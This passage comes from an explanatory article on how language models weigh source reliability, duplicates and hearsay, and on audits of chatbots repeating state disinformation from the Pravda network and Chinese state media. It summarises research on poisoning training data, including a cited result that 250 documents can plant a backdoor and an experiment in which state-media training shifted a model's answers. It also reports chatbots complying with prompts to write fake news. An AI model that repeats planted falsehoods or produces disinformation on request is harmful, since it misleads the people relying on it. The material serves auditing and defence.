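Asking a model to be balanced seems to have even less effect. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) splits an answer into separate claims and has a language model label every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. The score is the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict. An answer that says everyone should get a vaccine gets a bad score if two of its four documents mention allergies. Adding an exception for people with allergies fixes this,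 because a document then counts as support if it backs either part of the sentence.

On 100 contentious questions, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 51.3% with an ordinary prompt and 50.4% and 50.2% with two prompts that asked for balance. GPT-5.4-Nano improved by less than two points. Qwen3-32B improved by about two points with the first of these balance prompts and got worse with the second. Testers can still use the method on answers that aren't numbers. When Gemini 3.5 Flash did the labeling, the method was right about whether a claim had conflicting evidence in 93% of 2,293 examples.

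### Whether the outlet makes a difference

A model should weigh a source's reputation as well as the figures it gives. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, using 132 real news outlets and about 670,000 trials. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that an outlet had given a certain figure, and asked again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. They rated each outlet's reliability by combining several published ratings.

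The size of the change in the model's answer correlated only weakly with the outlet's reliability (0.03) and its popularity (0.07). Even the larger correlation accounts for only half a percent of the variation. Questions with large answers produce large changes whatever the source, which could hide a real effect. But when Ashkinaze and colleagues compared outlets on the same question, the more reliable one produced the larger change only 51% or 52% of the time.

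The 13 models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, Mixtral-8x7B, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and seven OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. Newer and larger models were better at accepting figures that improved on their own answer, but no better at telling good outlets from bad. Across all trials, models moved from a wrong answer towards the truth in 21.3%, moved from a wrong answer further from the truth in 22.1%, and abandoned a correct answer in another 8.2%.

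Perhaps a news outlet's rating should not matter for questions like these. Many were trivia or old statistics, such as Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984, and a site with poor political coverage may still copy such a number correctly. Suppose a model's own answer has a 30% chance of being right, and an outlet that gets such facts right 95% of the time gives a different one. Leaving aside the chance that both are wrong, the odds favour the outlet by about 44 to 1. If the outlet is right only 85% of the time, the odds still favour it by about 13 to 1. The model should switch to the outlet's answer in both cases, so its changes of mind should be the same size.

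The rating starts to matter when the model is fairly sure of its own answer. If that answer has a 90% chance of being right, the odds are about 2 to 1 for the better outlet and about 1.6 to 1 against the weaker one. A test of source discernment would therefore be more convincing if it used questions the model has good reason to be confident about, and outlets known to differ in reliability on that kind of fact. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that credibility can depend on the subject, and they used news outlets partly because those cover many topics.

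Models have some information about these outlets but make little use of it. When a prompt had them rate each outlet before answering again, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with the composite. The changes in their answers then correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, and the correlation with the composite rose to 0.09. When another prompt told models to consider first whether their original answer was correct, they kept more of their correct answers. A prompt to combine the old and new evidence in a Bayesian way made models somewhat more sensitive to the source, but they changed their answers too much and gave up correct ones more often.

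Reputation has a much larger effect when the model has to judge the source itself. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed image-reading models a news page and changed only the newspaper's name or logo. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they studied most closely, gave eight outlets credibility scores that had a correlation of 0.88 with professional ratings, and the brand outweighed the quality of the article's evidence by about 1.8 to 1. However, the question was "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?", and it is sensible to use the newspaper's name to answer that, so the result doesn't show that the model would believe a badly sourced claim because a good newspaper printed it.

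Models also respond strongly to the source of a claim when two sources conflict and nothing else separates their claims. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on pairs of conflicting data tables, each attributed to an invented source. The tables described invented people, places and organisations, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. Eleven models preferred government agencies and newspapers to named individuals and social media users. All of them favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers.

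### Copies and independent reports

Repetition was enough to reverse those preferences. Schuster and colleagues showed models conflicting tables from a government agency and a social media user, then added support for the user's version in three ways. The table below shows how far each addition shifted the models' preferences on average.

| What the model saw in support of the user's claim | Shift |
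|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| The same user's table twice | 30.0 points |
| One table naming both users as its sources | 6.2 points |

A claim should gain some weight when a second user makes it, but none when the same user's claim is simply repeated. The models did nearly the opposite. With two copies of the user's claim, all 13 preferred it to the government's. Telling the models to assess the credibility of each source and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preference.

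Schuster and colleagues got better results by training Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer with and without a repeated table, and combining this with a prompt about credibility. The effect of repetition fell by up to 79.2%, and the model kept at least 72.5% of its original source preferences. They note that removing the duplicates would have worked just as well with such simple material. Web documents are harder to deduplicate because they are rarely identical. A system that deletes a repeated claim without recording who made it also loses evidence when the sources are independent.

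Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested whether models respond to independence when the text says where each report came from. In one comparison, two people pass on either the same observation or two separate ones. With Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report changed 2.0% of choices, adding a second person who relayed the same observation changed 5.7%, and replacing the relayed observation with a separate one changed 58.7%. This is much closer to what models should do than the other study's repetition results. The difference may come partly from the studies using different models, but stating where each report came from probably helped too.

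In another test, Zhang and colleagues present two sources that disagree, one of which has been right in 7 of its last 8 reports and the other in 4 of 8. They then swap the track records and leave everything else unchanged. If the first record suggests a reliability of about 80% and the second about 50%, the odds favour the better source by 4 to 1, so a model that has to choose should switch sides every time. The table shows the net change in percentage points, along with the effect of independence in a separate set of eight conditions.

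| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 70 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 0.4 |

Every model tested here could say which source had the better record, but some ignored that record when choosing, so asking a model which source is more reliable reveals little about how it will answer. One test of each kind of evidence isn't enough either. GPT-6 Sol seemed to ignore whether its sources were independent in the eight conditions, but in another test its choices changed by 42 points depending on whether two people relayed one observation or two.

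Some models that gave little weight to track records gave them more when prompted differently. Restating the relevant facts just before the decision raised the effect of swapping records from 1 point to 26 in Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 in Qwen3.6-27B. Adding a rule for how to weigh the evidence raised it to about 65 in both. Arranging the facts in a ledger without the rule made no clear difference. Nothing worked in the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the only other model on which Zhang and colleagues tried these prompts.

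They also tested a prompt with extra text of similar length that was unrelated to the evidence. This text alone cut the effect of report order in Qwen3.5-27B from 42 points to 16. A tester who had compared a carefully worded instruction only with no instruction would have credited the wording with most of that improvement.

### Hearsay and the weight of earlier evidence

A fact and a report of it should have different effects, just as seeing a ball's colour differs from hearing a collaborator name it. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a short description of a scene and asked how likely a statement about it was. The models then got one more sentence, introduced either as something they had learned or with the words "Someone said that".

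Learned facts moved the probability in the right direction by 16 to 29 points on average. In 13 of 15 set-ups, hearsay moved it 2.0 to 8.9 points less. The set-ups included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Doubt about the speaker is a reason for a smaller movement, but nobody knows how much smaller it should be, because the materials record only the right direction. In seven of the set-ups, hearsay also moved the probability the wrong way more often, which doubt about the speaker seldom justifies.

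The wording of a test can therefore affect its result. Ashkinaze and colleagues checked whether their models had ignored outlets because they had only the user's word for what the outlets had said. They told GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini that a web search had verified the quotation, or presented it as a retrieved snippet. The results were similar.

Systems that summarise what they have read face a further problem, because two models can give the same answer now and respond very differently to the next document. Suppose one person has seen one head in two coin tosses and another has seen 20 in 40, and both began by treating every bias of the coin as equally likely. Both should give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. If it comes up heads, the first should move to 60% and the second only to about 51%.

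In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much weight nine open models, with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters, gave to earlier evidence. They showed each model either a list of 64 coin tosses or a sentence giving the number of heads and tails, then added new tosses and measured how far its estimate moved. From this they worked out how many new tosses the earlier evidence was worth. The right answer is 64 in both cases. Depending on the model, the list was worth 20 to 53 tosses and the summary 9 to 151. Larger models were no closer to 64 than smaller ones.

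When the model first wrote out the counts as a reasoning step, the same evidence carried the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. The model then relied on those counts even when they were wrong, so a program should do the counting where possible. Coin tosses are much simpler than documents, but a system that summarizes 64 customer reviews as "mostly positive" loses the number it needs to judge how much the 65th should matter.

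### A procedure for testing and using a model

These experiments suggest the following steps, though no one has tested them all together.

1. Check each source alone before combining any of them, and ask for a specific flaw with the calculation that shows it. Models were often good at this, but the benefit to the final answer is an inference, because Pradhan and Goley did not feed the reviews back into the threads. A general complaint is useless, since the models complained about valid claims as well. For intervals and p-values, a short program is safer than a language model.
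2. Have the model rate each source before its claim goes into the answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues showed that rating first makes models more responsive to reliability, although only slightly when measured against the published ratings. Hiding the claim while the model rates the source is a further precaution that they did not test.
3. Collapse duplicates into one copy and list everyone who published it. The 6-point shift for a single table with two named users, compared with 34 for two tables, is direct evidence for this in simple material. For paraphrased web pages it remains an inference. The list then has to go through a check of how many independent sources it represents.
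4. State each source's track record and where its information came from, and add a rule for weighing them. This clearly helped two Qwen models and failed in a third.
5. Write out how much evidence there is on each side before asking for a conclusion. The support for this comes from coin tosses.
6. Run the finished system on three versions of the same report, with valid figures, impossible figures and no figures. If the influence scores are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.40, the impossible figures have kept 75% of the added pull of the valid ones. The version with no figures is essential, because without it a tester can't tell whether the model has credited the bad numbers or only the method. A version with irrelevant extra text does the same job for instructions.

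The last step needs more cases than people might expect. Suppose a system sides with the analyst in 60% of threads with valid figures and 55% of those with impossible ones. With 100 threads of each kind, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, so the 5-point difference could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 of each, the margin is about 4 points, which is smaller than the difference.

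A tester also has to repeat the work for each new model, because results don't carry over reliably from one version to the next. Swapping the sources' track records changed GPT-5.4's choices by 6 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 100. The newest models tested on the impossible-figure threads were GPT-5.4 and the Claude 4.5 models, and the newest in the test of news outlets was GPT-5. Researchers have tested newer models, such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on track records or hearsay, but good results there don't show that a model will catch an impossible interval.

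## Check whether disinformation has reached a deployed system

When researchers test how a model weighs its sources, they choose every document it sees. A chatbot in public use searches the open web, where anyone can publish, so auditors have to test it from the outside. They ask about claims they know to be false and count how often the chatbot repeats them. Audits of state-backed disinformation have reported failure rates from 5% to 57%. Much of that range comes from which questions the auditors ask and what they count as a failure, though the chatbots also differ.

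### The Pravda network

The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, linked it to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the network had 150 sites and published about 3.6 million articles a year. *Mistral’s Le Chat, Europe’s Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026) reports that the network had grown to 370 sites, 286 of them active, by April 2026.

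Hardly anyone reads these sites, and one in English averaged 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news outlets, concludes that their real audience is AI systems. John Mark Dougan, an American who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes leaked Russian documents with a similar aim.

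This is evidence of intent, but it doesn't show that the plan works. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out that Kremlin campaigns often inflate their influence to justify their budgets.

### Four audits

In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network. It used three prompts for each claim: an "innocent" one that asked about the claim neutrally, a "leading" one that asked for details as if the claim were true, and a "malign" one meant to make the chatbot produce disinformation. A month later, Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots in Manchester and Bern, entering each prompt four times in each city. Five of their 13 prompts came from NewsGuard's report.

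The British think tank Demos studied a different operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. It presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary company, founded it, and the US and EU have sanctioned it. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) summarises the study, which Miller led. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the researchers put 50 claims from ten of the Foundation's articles to five models in English, French and German.

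In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to test AI chatbots with 30 questions about false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had pushed since December 2025 (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*).

| Audit | False claims | Answers | What counts against the chatbot | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 from the Pravda network | 450 | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 33.6% |
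| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts on Pravda claims | 416 | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Demos, 2026 | 50 from the Foundation | 3,000 | Endorsing the claim, repeating it uncritically or treating it as a legitimate part of the debate | 16.6% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | 30 from China, Iran and Russia | 30 questions per chatbot | Not debunking the claim | about 25% |

The last column does not show a trend or a ranking, because the audits used different chatbots. The two from 2025 tested models that are now old, and even Demos's study included small or outdated ones. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that the model Demos had used, GPT-4.1 Mini, was retired and had been available only to developers. Mistral said that Demos had tested a raw model instead of its finished product.

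### How the questions change the result

In Blachez's audit of Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, how often the chatbot repeated false claims depended heavily on the style of question. The audit covered ten false claims about the war in Iran. In English, Le Chat repeated one of the ten in response to innocent prompts, six in response to leading prompts and eight in response to malign ones. The overall rate was 50% because each style made up a third of the test. If 90% of real questions were innocent, 8% leading and 2% malign, the same results would give an overall rate of about 15%.

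Malign prompts also differ from the other two styles because they test whether a chatbot prevents misuse. A person who asks for a fake news story about a downed fighter jet knows the story is false or doesn't care. A chatbot that complies has failed that test, but this doesn't show that disinformation has misled it. Auditors should report results for the three styles separately, but NewsGuard's March 2025 report gives only the combined figure.

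Obscure claims are riskier than famous ones. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, 34 answers cited a Pravda site. Of these, 14 came from the five NewsGuard prompts, about 9% of the answers to those prompts. The other 20 came from five prompts that closely matched very specific Pravda stories, such as ones about biological laboratories in Armenia, and made up about 13% of the answers to that group. The remaining three prompts dealt with claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and none of the 96 answers to them cited Pravda.

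Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to data voids, which are questions with so little trustworthy material that poor material dominates the search results. Three of the four chatbots answered a repeated prompt almost identically each time, so the 416 answers provide less evidence for this explanation than their number suggests. If each prompt counts as one observation, finding no citations for three famous claims is compatible with a true citation rate as high as 63%.

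The same problem makes the results of monthly audits vary widely from month to month. Eleven chatbots answering three prompts on each of ten claims produce 330 answers, but the answers aren't independent, because most chatbots repeat some falsehoods and hardly any repeat others. If answers about the same claim have a correlation of 0.3 (an illustrative figure), the 330 are worth about 31 independent ones. The margin of error is then about 15 points, compared with about 5 for 330 independent answers. Testing more claims would reduce the margin much more than testing more chatbots.

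### What counts as a failure

The result of NewsGuard's 2024 audit of claims from Dougan's fake news sites depends on the definition of failure. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces the counts for the audit's 570 answers.

| Definition of failure | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| States the false claim as fact | 152 of 570 | 27% |
| States it as fact or repeats it with a caveat | 181 of 570 | 32% |
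| Repeats it in either way or refuses to answer | 325 of 570 | 57% |
| Repeats it in either way, leaving refusals out of the total | 181 of 426 | 42% |

Demos's result is just as sensitive to what counts as a failure. Another 30.9% of the answers discussed the topic without warning the user about the sanctioned source. Counting those as failures would raise the rate from 16.6% to 47.5%. An answer should count only if it relied on the Foundation, since one that used only good sources had no reason to mention it.

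The first two audits disagree widely on how often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's claims, but they nearly agree on how often chatbots cite it. In NewsGuard's audit, 56 of the 450 answers (12%) linked to a Pravda article containing disinformation. Alyukov and colleagues found that 8% of answers cited a Pravda site. The German broadcaster NDR got such citations for 2 of 30 queries (7%), according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

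Citing Pravda and repeating its claims are separate problems. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but nearly all the Pravda citations came from Microsoft's Copilot. Only four answers cited Pravda in support of a false claim. Most of the other answers that cited Pravda cast doubt on the claim, although about a third of them presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". A user could reasonably take that to mean the evidence was balanced.

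### What to compare the chatbot with

A failure rate of 25% should be compared with that of search engines, which people who don't ask a chatbot will probably use. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that NPR put its questions to six chatbots and four search engines, and that the chatbots failed less often. For this comparison, a chatbot failed if it did not challenge the false narrative in any way, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information.

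That definition favors search engines, because a page with nine false links and one accurate one passes. This makes the chatbots' advantage more convincing than it would be under an equal standard. Russia had shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv, and when asked why Ukraine had bombed it, every chatbot pointed out the false premise.

The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the false narratives, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. These results are harder to compare because Google showed a summary for all but three questions and Bing for fewer than half. If Bing's summaries tended to appear for harder questions, the comparison would make them look worse than it should.

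Google objected that the questions were "rare" and not representative of normal use. An audit like this can't measure how often ordinary users encounter falsehoods, because the auditors choose the questions. As a hypothetical example, if one question in 10,000 touched on a false claim from a campaign and the chatbot failed on a quarter of those, one answer in 40,000 would be affected. A service that answers a billion questions a day would still give 25,000 such answers daily. Only the companies have the records needed to calculate the real figures.

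### Refusing to answer or getting it wrong

A chatbot can avoid repeating falsehoods by refusing to answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that between August 2024 and August 2025, refusals and other non-responses fell from 31% to zero, while repeated falsehoods rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search. Chatbots that used to say an event was too recent for them now look it up and sometimes find disinformation.

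The chatbots also debunked more claims. The table adds two rounds between those dates, taken from NewsGuard's *April 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) and *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

| Response | August 2024 | April 2025 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not answer | 31% | 13% | 5% | 0% |
| Repeated the claim | 18% | 28% | 20% | 35% |
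| Debunked the claim | 51% | 58% | 75% | 65% |

NewsGuard's usual "fail rate" adds the first two rows together. By that measure, the chatbots improved from 49% to 35% over the year. The trade-off also looks less inevitable in the July round, when non-responses had fallen by 26 points since the previous August but repeated falsehoods had risen by only two. Repeated falsehoods jumped to 35% a month later, though much of that rise could be due to a different set of claims. In January 2026 the figure was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026).

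Whether more answers are better depends on how much harm a false one does. If a false answer does *L* times as much harm as a correct one does good, and silence does neither, the chatbot should answer only when its chance of being right is above

$$\frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a falsehood does as much harm as a debunk does good, answering is better than silence only when the system is right more than half the time. If a falsehood does three times as much harm, the system must be right more than 75% of the time. Between the two Augusts, the share of prompts that went unanswered fell by 31 percentage points, while debunks rose by 14 points and falsehoods by 17. About 45% of the additional answers were therefore right, which is slightly worse than silence even when the harm and the good are equal (*L* = 1).

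A chatbot can also report what it found and where the information came from. When NPR and NewsGuard asked how many people had signed a petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign, ChatGPT answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. In a data void, this kind of answer is often the best possible. NewsGuard's method counts a statement such as "I do not have enough context to make a judgment" as a failure. That is fair when a good debunking exists, but otherwise it penalises honest uncertainty.

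### What has reached the training data

A campaign can also get into the text that developers use for training. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

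Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains roughly 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 Pravda articles were in one release, they would make up only 0.002% of it. That is still far more than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor, but those documents were all used to train a model to give one response to one cue. Pravda's articles cover thousands of subjects and compete with other writing on most of them.

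To find out whether propaganda from the archive had reached a model, DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening of an article and checked whether the model could complete it. They used a base model, one without the later training that turns it into an assistant, because that training hides what the model has memorised. The results were uneven:

- The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.
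- It reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.
- It reproduced nothing from the articles of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms. Their pages load the text with a script that Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so the archive had saved empty pages.
- DFRLab could not test Pravda, because most of its articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

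DFRLab's results show that Pravda's articles are in the archive and that one model memorised some other propaganda. They don't establish its claims that LLM training data "has already been compromised" and that Pravda's articles will almost certainly skew future answers. Developers filter the archive before training, as the Doppelgänger result suggests, so the articles may have been removed. A model that can reproduce an article may also have been trained on many rebuttals of it. To show an effect on answers, someone would have to train the same model with and without the material and compare the results.

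### State-controlled media

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies, one of which ran such a comparison using material from Chinese state media.

The first study searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for runs of five words that matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, a rate roughly 41 times that of Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched. In the second study, commercial models completed distinctive phrases from state media 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed ordinary web text.

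In the third study, Waight and colleagues further trained an open model, Llama-2-13b, on state media. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese about Chinese politics. If the training had no effect, the figure would be about 50%. The shift also appeared in other languages, especially those with similar writing systems.

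The fourth and fifth studies tested commercial models by asking the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine annotators, who did not know which answer was which, rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's institutions and leaders in 75.3% of comparisons. The pattern also appeared with questions from real users. The sixth study found, across 37 countries that each have one dominant language, that models gave answers more favourable to the government in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

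The sixth study is correlational, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge, and the commercial audits can't isolate the cause either. People who write in Chinese may hold different opinions for other reasons, or avoid criticism because it is dangerous. The training experiment shows that state media can produce such a difference, but not how much of the difference in commercial models comes from state media. A favourable answer may also be true, and there is no standard for how favourable an answer about a government should be.

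This influence falls between natural bias and targeted deception. A government that scripts newspaper articles is deliberately trying to change what readers believe, but it doesn't have to know that language models exist. Developers collect whatever people have published in Chinese, and the government has greatly influenced that material by publishing some articles and blocking others. In the thermometer example, this is like the owner altering the log to fool the neighbours, and a machine reading it years later.

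A government that isn't targeting the model won't change its articles to get past a developer's filter, so the filter may keep working. But Waight and colleagues warn that states now have more reason to use their control of the media to shape models' output. A state that did so would be an adversary with an enormous supply of documents.

### Find the cause before choosing the remedy

A false answer with a link to Pravda doesn't show that the campaign caused the error. The chatbot may have accepted a false premise in the question, reproduced a claim from its training data, or fabricated an answer and attached a link to it. *Haversack of RAG*, a post on the flyingpenguin blog, makes this objection to the Demos study, which did not separate the effects of retrieval from those of training.

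The post also disputes Demos's evidence that the Foundation designed its pages for AI systems. Miller reports that 98% of the pages gave AI crawlers unlimited permission to extract text. According to flyingpenguin, one setting that Demos treated as a sign of targeting is a default in a standard website plugin and appears on Demos's own site. The same setting is in the code of Abu-Fadel's article about the NPR test. If 98% of propaganda pages and 70% of ordinary pages have such a setting, its likelihood ratio is only 1.4.

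Alyukov and colleagues argue that deliberate manipulation doesn't explain the Pravda citations, because they appeared only for niche questions and a successful campaign should affect famous topics as well. But a campaign could also succeed only on topics where it has no competing sources. When propagandists invent a story, they also create a data void, because nobody has yet written about something that didn't happen. Le Chat, for example, confirmed a false story that the German chancellor had bought a Boeing 747 to turn into a "doomsday plane", citing a fake news site whose owner had registered the domain one day before publishing the story. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but think that Pravda does not, since it republishes pro-Kremlin material on every subject.

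An auditor can separate the causes by changing one at a time. Suppose the auditor asks neutral questions about 200 false claims that a network has published and gets these hypothetical results.

| Condition | False claims repeated |
|---|---|
| Normal web search | 24 of 200 |
| Network's pages, and copies of them, hidden from the search | 10 of 200 |
| Web search switched off | 9 of 200 |
| Normal web search, with one reliable article on each claim added | 4 of 200 |
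| Normal web search, with 200 similar claims that the auditor made up and never published | 8 of 200 |

Hiding the network's pages prevents 14 of the 24 errors, so those pages were a cause. Adding a reliable article prevents 20, so the lack of good sources was also a cause. The two numbers add up to more than 24 because many of the errors needed both a false page and the absence of a true one. It can therefore be a mistake to ask whether the campaign or the data void caused the errors. If hiding the network had made no difference but adding reliable articles had still helped, the auditor could have blamed the void alone. The last row shows how often the chatbot accepts a claim for which no source can exist.

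The operator of a chatbot can run all of these tests. An outsider can approximate them by connecting a developer version of the model to a search program and filtering the search results. The tests still wouldn't show whether the network meant to influence AI systems.

Different causes call for different remedies:

- If the campaign's pages cause the errors, the operator can remove them from the search results. Blocking domains is not enough. The Decoder reports that after Copilot stopped quoting Pravda in March 2025, it began citing the network's posts on the Russian social media site VK. Pravda links also appear on Wikipedia, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025). The operator also has to match the text of the articles.
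- If good sources are missing, blocking bad ones will at best leave the chatbot with nothing to say. Alyukov and colleagues recommend warnings on searches that hit a data void, and cooperation between search engines and news organisations to fill the void in advance.
- If the chatbot accepts false premises, its developer needs to train it to check them. Users can help themselves by asking it to look at the evidence again. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that the second answer is usually better, though this is his experience and not a measured result.
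- If the material is already in the training data, the developer can filter it out before training the next model, as DFRLab recommends. Filters for poor writing probably won't catch it, so the developer needs lists of known campaign articles.

State media need a different approach, because they may account for a large share of what is written in a language on some subjects. Deleting all state media text would also remove accurate reports on floods, train timetables and football. A developer could instead give documents that match state media less weight in training and have the chatbot consult sources in several languages. The developer could then ask the same political question in each language, as Waight and colleagues did, to see whether the gap between the answers had narrowed, though this would not show which answer was better.
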